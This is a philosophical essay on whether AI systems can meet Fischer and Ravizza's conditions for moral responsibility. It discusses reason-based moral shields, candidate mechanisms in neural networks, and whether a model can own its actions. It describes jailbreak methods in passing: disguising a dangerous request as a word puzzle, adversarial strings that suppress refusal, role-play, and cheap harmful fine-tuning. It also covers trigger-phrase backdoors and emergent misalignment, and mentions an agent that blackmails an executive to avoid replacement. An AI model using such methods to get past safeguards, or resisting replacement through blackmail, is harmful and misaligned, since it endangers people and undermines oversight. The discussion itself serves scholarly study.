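As with other proxies, we can tell the two kinds of policy apart by varying the need for help and the signs of reward separately. A model that helps only when a grader seems to be watching is much more like the shopkeeper than a model that helps whenever someone is in need is. The answer also works less well for a system that calculates expected reward each time it acts, since reward is part of how such a system decides now.

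### Building the reason into the choice

Baum and colleagues propose a design in which moral reasons directly restrict a reward-trained agent. Their example is a grid with two shores and a narrow bridge. The agent earns its reward by delivering a package across the bridge as fast as possible. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes that person in.

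The agent has a *reason theory*, a list of rules that each link a moral fact to a type of action, with an order of priority among them. It starts empty. After some training it might contain two rules:

- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

At each step, the agent receives labels for the moral facts present and finds the rules that apply. If two rules conflict, the agent follows the one with higher priority, or picks one at random if neither has priority. A *shield* then removes every move that does not fit the chosen obligation, and the reward-trained policy chooses among the remaining moves.

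Suppose someone is drowning and someone else is blocking the bridge. The agent has no priority between its rules and happens to choose to wait, so the shield removes the option of moving onto the bridge, and the person drowns. A *moral judge*, which can be a human or a program, then tells the agent that it should have attempted a rescue *because* someone was drowning. The agent already has the rescue rule (it would add it if it didn't), and it now ranks that rule above the one it followed, so next time it attempts the rescue.

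The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots making moral distinctions in war will sometimes make mistakes, and should be able to respond to human blame. The moral judge is a simple version of this. Its feedback is more informative than a low reward because it includes the reason for the judgment.

The design handles unfaithful explanations well. If the agent reports that it went onto the bridge because someone was drowning, it can take that reason from the same rule that restricted its moves. If no one were drowning, the obligation would disappear, so the reason affects what the agent does, at least through the shield. The policy still pursues reward among the remaining moves.

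But Baum and colleagues supply in advance much of what a real agent would have to work out, including the labels for moral facts and the moves that count as waiting or rescuing. They had not yet tested the design, and they leave the problem of inconsistent feedback for later work. The agent's actions are only as well justified as the reasons the judge teaches it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops the approach further, with agents that recognise such reasons and infer obligations from them.

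Strict priorities cause a further difficulty. After one correction, the agent puts rescue above waiting however many people are on the bridge. The judge may then say that it should have waited because *five* people were there. If the agent has only the label "someone is on the bridge", each rule ends up ranked above the other. A new label for crowds would fix this case, but somebody would have to think of it. Graff has developed a logic that gives reasons numerical weights, so that several weaker reasons can add up. He has also sketched how a system could learn the weights, much as a neural network does.

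## What counts as the mechanism in a neural network?

This question has no settled answer, and the answer we choose can decide whether a language model has guidance control. The test for responsiveness keeps the mechanism the same while the reasons change, so we can apply it only if we can tell whether the mechanism has changed. That was hard to tell with the council's model once a new instruction made it take account of the baby.

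Fischer relies on intuitions about clear cases to identify the mechanism behind a person's action, and we seldom need more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that he and Ravizza have "no principled basis" for telling mechanisms apart. Fischer suggests that this difficulty is not fatal to their theory. He may be right about people, but a language model has many more candidate mechanisms, and we have few intuitions about them.

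### Too narrow or too broad

Philosophers who study knowledge call a similar difficulty the *generality problem*. Some hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Suppose you look out at dusk and believe that your neighbour is at her gate. The process might be "seeing", "seeing a face in poor light" or "seeing this face through this window at 8.14 this evening". The last happens only once, so it is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable, depending on whether your neighbour is there. But if the process is just "seeing", a glimpse at dusk counts as no less reliable than a long look at noon.

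Whether a model's mechanism responds to reasons depends on how narrowly we describe it. If we describe it as "answering this exact text with these weights and this random seed", it can give only one answer, so it responds to no reasons. If we describe it as "producing text with a neural network", it responds to almost any reason, because some neural network would respond to that reason.

We can't tell from Fischer and Ravizza's examples where to stop between these extremes. They treat ordinary practical reasoning as one mechanism, although people use it both to buy concert tickets and to plan murders. Yet they hold that if a strong reason gave Brown, the Plezu addict, extra energy, he would be acting on a different mechanism. If extra energy can change the mechanism, perhaps a few extra words in a prompt can too.

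### Seven candidates

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mechanism is whatever narrower range of the agent's characteristics actually caused the action. In an agent built on a language model, at least seven things might fit this description:

- A *single pass* is one run of calculations through the network, which gives the probabilities for one fragment of text.
- A *circuit* is a group of components inside the network that together do a particular job, such as detecting harmful requests.
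- The *weights* are the same in every conversation with the model.
- The *weights with their prompt* include the developer's standing instructions, and perhaps the conversation so far.
- The *run of reasoning* is everything the model writes between reading a request and finishing its answer.
- A *persona* is a character that the model plays, with its own typical aims and manner. Training makes one persona the default, usually a helpful assistant, but the model can play others.
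- The *full agent* is the model together with its tools, its stored memory and the software that connects them.

### A disguised request

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to make a poison gas, and it refuses because people could die. Another user hides the name of the gas in a word puzzle and asks how to make the answer. The assistant solves the puzzle and explains how to make the gas. The danger is a sufficient reason to refuse both requests. In tests, the assistant refuses 96 out of 100 plain requests but only 7 out of 100 disguised ones. We want to know whether it had guidance control when it explained how to make the gas.

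If the mechanism is the weights, the model probably met the responsiveness condition for guidance control. With the same weights, it recognises the danger in nearly every plainly worded request and refuses. It misses the danger in most disguised requests, but that pattern is understandable.

If the mechanism is instead a circuit, it doesn't respond to the danger of the gas as a reason. The circuits that solved the puzzle and supplied the instructions produced the answer, while the circuit that detects harmful requests stayed inactive. The active circuits would have kept producing instructions however dangerous the gas was. The table gives the verdict for each candidate.

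| Candidate | What we keep the same | Did the answer come from something responsive to moral reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | The weights and every word so far | No, because only one result is possible |
| Circuit | The circuits that solved the puzzle and wrote the answer | No, because they would answer whatever the danger |
| Weights | The trained numbers | Yes, because they lead to refusal of most plain requests |
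| Weights with prompt | The weights and the instructions | Yes if the puzzle is a reason-giving input that we may vary, no if it is part of the prompt that we keep |
| Run of reasoning | The kind of reasoning the model wrote | Yes if it considered whether to help, no if it only solved a puzzle |
| Persona | The character that answered | Yes if it was the usual assistant, probably not if the puzzle brought out a reckless character |
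| Full agent | The model, tools and memory | Yes, and its memory might even show that this user asked plainly yesterday |

People can therefore choose the mechanism that gives the verdict they want, either the weights to blame the assistant or a circuit to excuse it. The 7 refusals don't settle the matter. If the mechanism is "solving puzzles", 7 refusals in 100 are more than enough for weak reactivity, but it still fails the moderate standard unless the dangers it recognises form an understandable pattern.

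The single pass seems the weakest candidate. The philosopher Calvin Normore suggested to Fischer that a responsible agent's rational faculty must be able to give a different output when its inputs and everything outside it stay the same, which a single pass can't do. But Fischer and Ravizza require only a capacity to respond differently to the actual reason, and Fischer denies that this capacity requires indeterminism.

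A single pass is also too short to count as a decision. In a passage that List quotes, Daniel Dennett describes a human being as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. Testing a single pass for responsiveness to moral reasons makes no more sense than testing a single cell.

### Several processes, one answer

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has shown both halves of this example in a single reply. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced which of the model's internal features influenced which others. They gave it a phrase whose initials spelled "bomb" and asked it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word, began to give instructions and then refused to continue.

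Separate pathways each supplied part of the word "bomb", and the model did not combine the parts internally before writing it. After writing the word, the model could detect the danger, but its tendency to finish a grammatical sentence delayed the refusal until the next sentence.

If each pass is a separate mechanism, an unresponsive mechanism started the instructions and a responsive one stopped them. If the whole run is the mechanism, it recognised the reason and acted on it, but late. The second description is more natural. If a clerk read out half a confidential letter before noticing the heading, we would say she was slow to notice, not that she had two mechanisms.

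Circuit studies also show that several processes can contribute to the same answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one pathway led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and another led directly from Dallas to Austin.

If a moral decision adds up contributions from several pathways, testing one pathway can mislead us. Suppose a model chooses whichever option has the higher score. "Comply" always scores 2. Recognising a danger to someone adds 1 to the score for "refuse", and the word "poison" adds 3.

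| Request | Score for "refuse" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, and contains "poison" | 4 | Refuses |
| Dangerous, without the word | 1 | Complies |
| Harmless, but contains "poison" | 3 | Refuses |

The pathway that recognises danger works correctly and contributes to the refusal in the top row, but the word "poison" determines what the model does in all three rows. To know whether the refusal came from a mechanism that responds to danger, we have to test all the pathways together that produced it.

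A circuit can contain its own Frankfurt case. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. They traced the answer "Mary" to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information between words. Some of these heads were backups that normally contributed little but took over when the researchers disabled the main ones.

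The backups are like Black, who guarantees the result without producing it. On Fischer's theory, an idle backup should be left out of the mechanism, so we need to know whether it was idle. Researchers often can't tell yet. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Circuits are therefore useful evidence about how an action came about, but a poor choice for the mechanism itself.

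### What a hostile prompt does

People who try to get forbidden answers out of a model use very different kinds of prompts, and a single account of them all would be mistaken.

Some prompts supply an apparent reason. A user may claim to be a toxicologist who needs to treat victims of the gas. If this is true, it may be a good reason to tell her something. If it is false and the model cannot check, she has deceived the model about the facts. A model that weighs her claim against the danger is still using its ordinary mechanism.

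The word puzzle hides a reason instead, so a model that misses the danger is like Kurt, who took John's lunch by mistake. Fischer would normally assign this excuse to the epistemic component of responsibility, not to guidance control. That seems right for a model that could have recognised the danger but didn't. If the model could not have recognised it, Todd and Tognazzini would say that it also lacked guidance control.

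Other prompts neither add a reason to comply nor hide a reason to refuse. An attacker can use a program to search for a string of meaningless characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when the string is added after it. The request is still in plain words, and a human reader would find nothing in the string that bears on whether to help.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examines what such a string does. In 13 open chat models, the researchers found a direction in the internal state that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In one model, they also found that the meaningless strings suppressed this direction. The strings' effect looks much more like that of a drug or an electrode than that of an argument, so there is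 a good case for calling it a change of mechanism.

We can look inside a model to tell whether it missed a danger or recognized it but was unable to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent how harmful a request is in a different direction from the one that triggers refusal. Some adversarial prompts weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, such a prompt weakens the model's reactivity to reasons but leaves its receptivity intact.

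For a given prompt, we can check whether the model still represents the danger. If it doesn't, the prompt probably concealed the reason. If it does, we have to find out whether another reason outweighed the danger or something blocked its effect on the response. A representation of sick patients who need treatment would be a competing reason, while a suppressed refusal signal with no competing reason present would be interference.

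Role-play is harder to classify. Suppose a user asks the model to play a poisoner who explains his methods. A human actor can play a poisoner without giving the audience a working recipe, because the actor still uses their own judgement. If the model gives the recipe, it may have lost its usual judgement along with its usual persona, or it may have kept that judgement and wrongly concluded that a recipe in a play is harmless. The recipe could be identical in both cases.

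### After further training

Now suppose nobody disguises anything, but a customer trains the assistant further on the customer's own examples. The assistant then explains how to make the gas to anyone who asks.

This need not take much training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only 10 harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20.

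The exact set of weights is too narrow a description of the mechanism. On that description, the customer has replaced the mechanism, and the assistant's 96 earlier refusals are no evidence of what it does now. But a little training on soup recipes also changes the weights, and nobody would conclude that the assistant now refuses dangerous requests by a new mechanism.

If the mechanism is the full agent, its name, tools and memory have survived the training, but it still seems wrong to count the 96 earlier refusals as evidence that it could have refused afterwards. We don't call a man responsive to reasons today because he listened to them before a brain injury. We have to test the assistant as it is when it acts. If the assistant now recognises no danger in 100 plain requests, it fails the moderate standard. But if it writes that people could die and then gives the instructions anyway, it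 is still receptive to the reason and may still have guidance control.

Training on one task can also change how a model behaves in many others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) called this *emergent misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the code's author had not mentioned to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave seriously bad answers, such as recommending that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original model gave none.

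The change in the model's behavior seems to have depended on what the training examples implied about the kind of character who would write them. Flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause it. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security, the model's other answers stayed normal. The training also hadn't simply removed a safeguard, since the new model refused explicitly harmful requests much more often than a model trained to comply with them.

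*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides more direct evidence for this. Researchers at OpenAI compared a model's internal features before and after such training. The feature that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's good conduct.

*Persona Vectors* (2025) located directions in smaller open models for three traits: evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. The further training moved a model along one of these directions, the more the model showed that trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

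These results make the persona a serious candidate for the mechanism. It affects conduct across many subjects, as a person's practical reasoning does, and researchers can measure and change it. The results also count against treating the weights as the mechanism. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Its answers to other questions then went wrong almost only when the prompt included the phrase.

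If the weights were the mechanism, this model would have a single mechanism whose moral responses depend on a meaningless phrase, a pattern no reasonable interviewer could make sense of. If the persona is the mechanism, the model has two, and the phrase switches between them. We can then test the responsiveness of each separately, which is more informative.

But a persona can be unstable. The model without a trigger gave acceptable answers to most of the selected questions, and asking the same question again could produce a different kind of answer. If the persona is the mechanism, the random draw may sometimes determine which mechanism operates. The luck objection then applies to the choice of persona as well as the choice of words.

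### A rule for telling mechanisms apart

Ishtiyaque Haji, whose theory is similar to Fischer's, is more specific about what has to stay the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he keeps fixed the *motivational base* of the desire that led to the action, which is everything that strengthens or weakens that desire, and the agent's *evaluative scheme*, which is what the agent considers valuable or worth doing. A severe addict's desire for a drug has an unusually strong motivational base, so the addict acts from a different mechanism than someone who merely likes the drug. According to the Encyclopedia, there is no reason why Fischer and Ravizza could not adopt this as a friendly amendment.

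For a language model, the rule might be to keep fixed what it treats as important and how strongly each kind of consideration moves it, and to vary only the facts of the case. This gives sensible verdicts:

- The puzzle leaves the mechanism unchanged, because danger still matters to the model, which has only failed to notice it.
- The meaningless string changes the mechanism, because it alters how strongly danger moves the model without altering any fact.
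- Training on soup recipes leaves the mechanism unchanged, and training on secretly flawed code probably changes it.
- The council's instruction changes the mechanism if it makes the model care about people it used to ignore. If the model only misunderstood whom the council wanted it to consider, the mechanism is the same.

The rule needs to allow changes that result from recognising a new fact. A new reason alters what pushes the agent towards or away from an action, so if we kept every influence fixed, no mechanism could react to anything. The rule also assumes that a model has something like an evaluative scheme, which critics such as Keshet would deny.

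With those reservations, this seems the best way to apply Fischer and Ravizza's theory to a language model. In most cases, the mechanism is then the model with its standing instructions and the persona they produce, and the user's message is the source of reasons. This approach also fits the level at which List thinks we should look for agency.

### Testing the agent instead

Some philosophers would avoid the question by dropping mechanisms and saying that the *agent* responds to reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most natural way to understand responsiveness. In its example, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo but would gladly pick up his electric guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked him to. This view faces the same problem that arises in the case of Black and Jones. If a demon stood by to make sure that Zappa kept playing the banjo, he would keep playing it even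 if Hendrix asked him to switch.

Carl Ginet suggested avoiding this problem by considering the dispositions the agent actually had, rather than those he would have had after an intervention. The demon never intervened, so the actual Zappa was disposed to do what Hendrix asked. Michael McKenna developed his own agent-based theory in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms* (2013).

Fischer calls Ginet's idea subtle and is open to it, but he suspects that the same problem will arise again. To test "the agent as he actually was", we need to know which changes would make him a different kind of agent. This may be a small worry with people, but with a model we would have to decide whether the agent includes the persona, the instructions or the puzzle it had just read. These are mostly the same candidates as before.

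Running many copies of the assistant makes this harder. Suppose a company runs 10,000 at once with the same weights and instructions, and one answers the puzzle while the others refuse plain requests. If all the copies together are the agent, it complied and refused at the same moment, and the refusals are its own. If each copy is a separate agent, the one that answered the puzzle may exist for only one conversation and never refuse anything.

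An agent-based theory therefore needs a rule for counting agents before it can test them. Testing one copy can provide evidence about another, since copies with the same weights and instructions are disposed to act alike. But copies with separate memories become less alike over time, and after a year of different conversations, one copy's refusals may be poor evidence of how another would act.

### Looking only at actual causes

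Carolina Sartorio argues in *Causation and Free Will* (2016) that we need neither mechanisms nor tests of the agent, because the actual causes of an action include more than philosophers have realised, such as absences of reasons. On her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, Zappa plays the banjo partly because Hendrix has not asked him to stop, and he is sensitive to reasons because many such absences help to explain what he does. The demon is irrelevant because he causes nothing.

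Applying this to the assistant would mean asking what caused one particular answer. When the assistant explains how to bake bread, the causes may include the absence of danger to anyone. If so, the answer is sensitive to danger even though none was present. When the assistant solves the puzzle and explains how to make the gas, the danger is present but not plainly stated. The lack of a plain statement may help cause the answer, but it is not the absence of a reason. The answer might still be sensitive to other reasons, such as a request to stop.

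Sartorio also needs the causes to form an understandable pattern, so she has to say which absences count and how many. Philosophers also disagree about whether an absence can cause anything. Some would say only that it helps to explain the action.

Copies cause her much less trouble, because each run has its own causes and nobody has to decide how many agents there are. She would need a detailed record of the run, including the prompt, the memory, the random numbers and the internal states. An engineer could then restart an exact copy from just before it answered, add a missing reason and see which internal steps changed, which we can't do with Zappa. But the restarted copy is evidence about the original run only if adding the reason leaves the rest of the process unchanged, so the experiment still depends on a judgement about what has to stay the same.

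## Can an AI system take responsibility for how it acts?

Language models readily write sentences such as "I take full responsibility for that mistake", but writing them is not enough for guidance control, which on Fischer's account requires an agent to have certain beliefs about itself. A trained system may be able to form some of these beliefs, unless belief or first-person thought requires consciousness. It is less clear that the beliefs would be based on the right kind of evidence, which Fischer and Ravizza also require.

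### Why the mechanism must be the agent's own

The ownership condition is meant to exclude agents whose way of deciding was secretly installed by someone else. Fischer and Ravizza imagine Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. A surgeon secretly operates on her brain, and she finds herself strongly opposed to abortion. Her new way of deciding still responds to reasons, since she would support abortion again if she recognised a good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza think she is not responsible for decisions she makes this way, because they are not yet hers.

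Fischer and Ravizza admit that this intuition is hard to argue for. The philosopher Michael Bratman, who had described a similar operation, thinks we may criticise the surgeon and still accept that she has created a responsible agent. They also disagree with him about Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists secretly implant a strong but not irresistible desire to be violent. Judith attacks a friend when they meet for coffee. Bratman blames her for giving in to the desire, but Fischer and Ravizza find this judgement too severe.

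Their explanation is that neither woman has *taken responsibility* for her new mechanism. In their 1998 book, which Fischer quotes in his later defence of the theory, this involves three conditions:

1. The agent sees itself as the source of its behaviour, in the sense that its choices and actions have effects in the world.
2. It accepts that it is a fair target of the reactive attitudes for how it exercises this power in certain contexts.
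3. Its view of itself in these two respects rests on the evidence in an appropriate way.

People take responsibility in this sense for a *kind* of mechanism, not for each action, and they do so before they act. A thief who denies everything may still have taken responsibility for the kind of practical reasoning that led him to steal. An agent does not need to know everything about how its mechanism works or where its inputs came from. A language model would therefore not have to understand its weights, just as people do not have to understand their neurons.

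Children normally come to meet the conditions through moral education. Suppose a boy pushes his sister and she falls. He sees that he caused the fall, and his parents are angry with him, although nobody was angry with the wind when it slammed a door on her fingers. After many such incidents, he comes to believe that his choices change things and that people may fairly react to him because of them. On Fischer's account, acquiring these beliefs makes certain mechanisms the child's own.

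Mary could go through a much shorter version of this process. Fischer and Ravizza allow that she might become responsible soon after the operation, perhaps by learning about it and accepting her new way of deciding.

### Seeing an action as one's own

An agent with tools sees the result of each command, so it has plenty of evidence that its outputs have effects. But the first condition also requires it to see *itself* as the source of those effects. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that awareness of one's own actions is the only condition for responsibility that we might reasonably doubt an AI system could ever meet.

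Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller give an example set during the COVID-19 pandemic. The authorities distribute a substance that changes the colour of people's noses if they have the disease. Marta takes it and looks in the mirror, but the light hides the change in her nose, so she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19". If Marta does not realise that she is the Marta he means, she learns that someone is doing something wrong without learning that *she* is. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller hold that she is not responsible for going out with the disease unless she can think of the action as her own.

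Philosophers call thoughts of this kind *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". A system does not get them just by having a name or label. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller adapt an argument by the philosopher David Lewis, using two robots from *Star Wars*. C3PO is describing events aloud, R2D2 is beeping, and each knows every impersonal fact about their surroundings, including what both robots are doing. Neither can work out from those facts alone which robot it is.

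Recognising an action as one's own is a practical problem for copies of a language model. Suppose two copies of an agent read a shared log recording that copy A deleted a customer's files by mistake. Both can explain why this was bad for the customer, but copy A also has to recognise that the mistake was its own. Its instructions could include "You are copy A", but that helps only if it connects "you" with the commands it is about to write.

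We could test this by changing only that line of the instructions. If an agent restores the files when the line names copy A but leaves the job to the other agent when the line names copy B, it has a state that guides action much as a first-person thought does.

Whether such a state is a first-person thought depends on which theory of first-person thought is right. Some philosophers explain these thoughts by conscious experience. If they are right, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller say, we are very far from knowing whether a machine could have such thoughts. Sebastián himself explains them by self-maintenance, the way living things preserve the conditions they need to go on existing. He and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine could not maintain itself too. A chatbot does nothing to keep its servers running, so it does not seem to maintain itself in this sense. An agent that blackmails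 an executive to avoid being replaced comes closer.

Other philosophers deny that first-person thoughts are a special kind of thought. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller conclude that if these philosophers are right, the common reluctance to treat machines as moral agents is probably unjustified.

### Disowning inserted words

Software usually marks which parts of a conversation the model wrote, but a developer can insert other words under the model's label. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) to test whether Claude models would disown words they had not chosen. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that the word was an accident.

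Lindsey next added the representation of bread to the model's internal state before the inserted answer. The model then accepted the word as intended more often, and made up a reason for choosing it.

The model's reply therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on whether the word suited the sentence. This is some evidence that a model can distinguish its own output from text that is only labeled as its own. But the model was also easy to fool. After the tampering, it treated something another person had put there as its own, much as Mary did.

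In another test, Lindsey added a concept to a model's internal state and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so this figure is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

Models can also learn about their own habits. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained two models on records of how one of them behaved. That model then predicted its own behaviour better than the other model, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to make risky economic choices without describing the choices as risky. The models then described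 themselves as inclined to take risks.

The first condition requires less than this, because an agent can see that its choices have effects without being able to describe its own character. Many people describe theirs badly. The experiments matter more for the third condition, because they suggest that some of what a model writes about itself depends on facts about that model.

### Being a fair target

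The second condition concerns how others may treat the agent. Fischer (2010), in a chapter of *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, separates *being* responsible from being *held* responsible. We hold someone responsible when we actually blame or resent her, even if we keep it to ourselves. She is responsible if she is the sort of being it makes sense to blame or resent. Resenting Fred, the man too frightened to leave his house, might only be unfair, rather than a category mistake like resenting a goldfish.

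People can hold a machine responsible even when it isn't, as drivers do when they swear at a car that won't start. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Daniel Tigard (2021) draws on current theories of responsibility to argue that we might have reason to hold AI systems responsible. One possible reason is that blame could improve how a system behaves.

Whether criticism has a lasting effect on an AI system depends on how the system works. A user's criticism can change a language model's next answer in the same conversation, but it does not change the weights, so the model may repeat the mistake with the next user. A child can remember his mother's anger without anyone arranging for it, but for criticism of a language model to last, the system must save it to memory or the developer must use it in training.

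Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller point out that an agent can be responsible for an action even if it ceases to exist immediately afterwards, so a system that retains nothing could still have been responsible for what it did. They also consider the objection that an AI system cannot convey "moral meaning" because it doesn't understand how its conduct affects its moral relationships with others. Defenders of this idea compare moral meaning with the meaning of words, so Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that a system able to hold an intelligible conversation may also be able to hold a moral one. They were writing about GPT-3, and current models converse far better. Still, a model could discuss blame intelligently without accepting that anyone may blame it.

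Alfred Mele describes a man in that position, a philosopher named Phil who has become convinced that determinism is true and that nobody is morally responsible for anything. Phil regards responsibility as a useful myth. He still cares about his own and other people's pleasure, pain and well-being, and acts accordingly. Most of us would continue to hold him responsible, but he does not see himself as a fair target of the reactive attitudes, so he fails the second condition.

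Fischer and Ravizza accept this result. They compare Phil with a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken, and with an addict who takes a drug because he knows he cannot resist it. They argue that all three lack a kind of "self-engagement" in what they do. They also doubt that Phil can really respect or resent anyone while believing that such attitudes are unjustified, and think he would only be acting as if he did.

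The comparison is not very convincing, because the sailor cannot steer and Phil can. Fischer later recognises this difference. The sailor and the addict fail the *first* condition, because they do not think their choices make the relevant difference, whereas Phil fails only the second.

The case looks even stranger when we apply it to trained systems. Suppose one company trains its model to believe that nobody can fairly blame a machine, and another trains an otherwise identical model to believe the opposite. Both models leak a patient's records for the same reasons. The second model has guidance control over the leak if its belief rests on suitable evidence and it meets all the other conditions. The first model does not, because of what its developer trained it to believe about blame.

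A machine without feelings might still meet the second condition. Mele asks about a community of beings without emotions who want others to do well and have beliefs about what they morally ought to do. Fischer and Ravizza answer that if responsibility means being open to moral judgements rather than to the reactive attitudes, the agent only has to regard itself as open to those judgements. A machine might be able to do that even if it could not feel guilt or understand why anyone resented it.

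### An apology and a belief

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes the character it hopes its models will have. This includes caring about the consequences of their actions, and owning their mistakes and learning from them as a mature adult would, without excessive anxiety. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so Claude may apologise because its training rewarded apologising, whether or not it believes anything about itself.

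Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, expects that identifying a model's beliefs from its internals will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. He cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann showing that probes for these beliefs can fail even on basic negated sentences. Another method treats a model's probability of agreeing with a sentence as its degree of belief. This works only if the model aims solely to tell the truth, so it cannot identify a lie or an apology meant only to placate a customer.

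Fleig-Goldstein would look instead for *commitments*. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, he says an agent committed to a norm must at least be prepared to criticise itself or accept criticism when it falls short, and to try to do better. A commitment differs from a tendency, because someone may tend to scroll through social media for hours without thinking she ought to.

Fleig-Goldstein proposes detecting commitments with a behavioural test he calls *meta-reflection*. A system passes if, when its own limitations change, it changes its strategy so that it still does as well as it can towards an aim. Suppose an assistant that normally checks every figure in a report has time to check only a few. If it checks the most important ones and marks the rest as unchecked, that is evidence of a commitment to accuracy. He argues that this capacity to adapt is necessary and sufficient for having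 a commitment.

The test's advantage is that an engineer could carry it out. But passing it does not show that the assistant meets Fischer's second condition, because it might manage its time this way without any view about whether people may blame it for a wrong figure.

A simpler test is to see when a system apologises and what it does next. Two hypothetical agents each receive 200 complaints. Each agent's log records 100 problems caused by the agent and 100 caused by the user.

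| Agent | Accepts blame for its own errors | Accepts blame for users' errors | Takes more care next time after its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite agent | 97 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Careful agent | 90 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

The polite agent admits fault for more of its mistakes, but it admits fault for almost everything. It probably apologises because users are annoyed. The careful agent's apologies depend on what it did, and it changes its conduct when it apologises. If either agent believes its actions caused the problems it apologises for, it is much more likely to be the careful one.

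### Does the belief rest on evidence?

Without the third condition, Mary's surgeon could implant the right beliefs about herself along with her new opinions, and Mary would own the result immediately. The condition also seems to exclude a self-description that developers simply train into a model. If a model writes "my actions have effects" only because its training examples contained that sentence, nothing it has observed about its actions supports the claim.

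But a belief that begins in training may later come to depend on evidence. A girl who believes that matches burn because her father told her so has better grounds once she has burned her finger. Developers may train an agent to say that it can send emails, and the agent may then learn from its logs which emails arrived. We can test whether its belief depends on this evidence by breaking the email tool. If the agent still reports that it sent the message when the log shows a failure, its belief about what it can do does not depend on the evidence.

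The careful agent would do well on such a test, which is some evidence that it meets the first condition in the way the third requires. This is so even though its ability to read the log came from training, because children also get much of their ability to weigh evidence from their upbringing. But Fischer and Ravizza's theory is historical, so they could still object if the agent's belief about itself came from the wrong kind of process.

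Evidence that an agent is a fair target of blame is harder to identify. The boy who pushed his sister learns that he is one largely from how others treat him, and nearly everyone treats him the same way. A language model's training data includes many descriptions of people blaming one another, but also many confident statements that nobody can blame a machine. Some users scold the model, while others treat it as a tool. A model that weighed this evidence fairly might be unsure whether it is a fair target. It would then fail the second condition because it had followed the evidence, as the third condition requires.

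Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution for Claude that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so the company does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. The same caution applies when a model accepts responsibility after training that encourages it to.

Telling a model the truth about its training might help it take responsibility for how it acts, as finding out about the operation might help Mary. The model can read how its developers trained it and consider whether it accepts the resulting way of deciding. But if the same training made acceptance almost certain, the model's agreement is weak evidence that it has taken responsibility. It would be more informative if the model accepted some parts of its training and gave good reasons for rejecting others.

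### Objections to the condition

Many philosophers reject the idea that agents must see themselves in a certain way to be responsible. Andrew Eshleman argues that being responsible does not depend on believing that one is. We do not usually excuse a person just because she thinks nobody can fairly blame her, and a bully who thinks this may seem worse for it. Fischer and Ravizza concede that this requirement is among the most contentious parts of their view. In its defence they cite Galen Strawson, who suggests that we are free, if we are, partly because we see ourselves as free.

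Neal Judisch, another critic, describes an agent who thinks he is responsible, and seems to be, yet fails to take responsibility in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. The third condition makes such cases easy to imagine. Suppose a man believes, only because a fortune-teller told him so, that his neighbours may fairly blame him. If he stole their bicycles, it would be odd to excuse him on the grounds that he had a poor reason for this belief.

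In *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* ("akrasia" is Greek for weakness of will), Ovenden (2018) argues that an agent can take responsibility for a process that responds suitably to reasons, and act intentionally through it, yet still not guide the action. If so, ownership and responsiveness together are not sufficient for guidance control.

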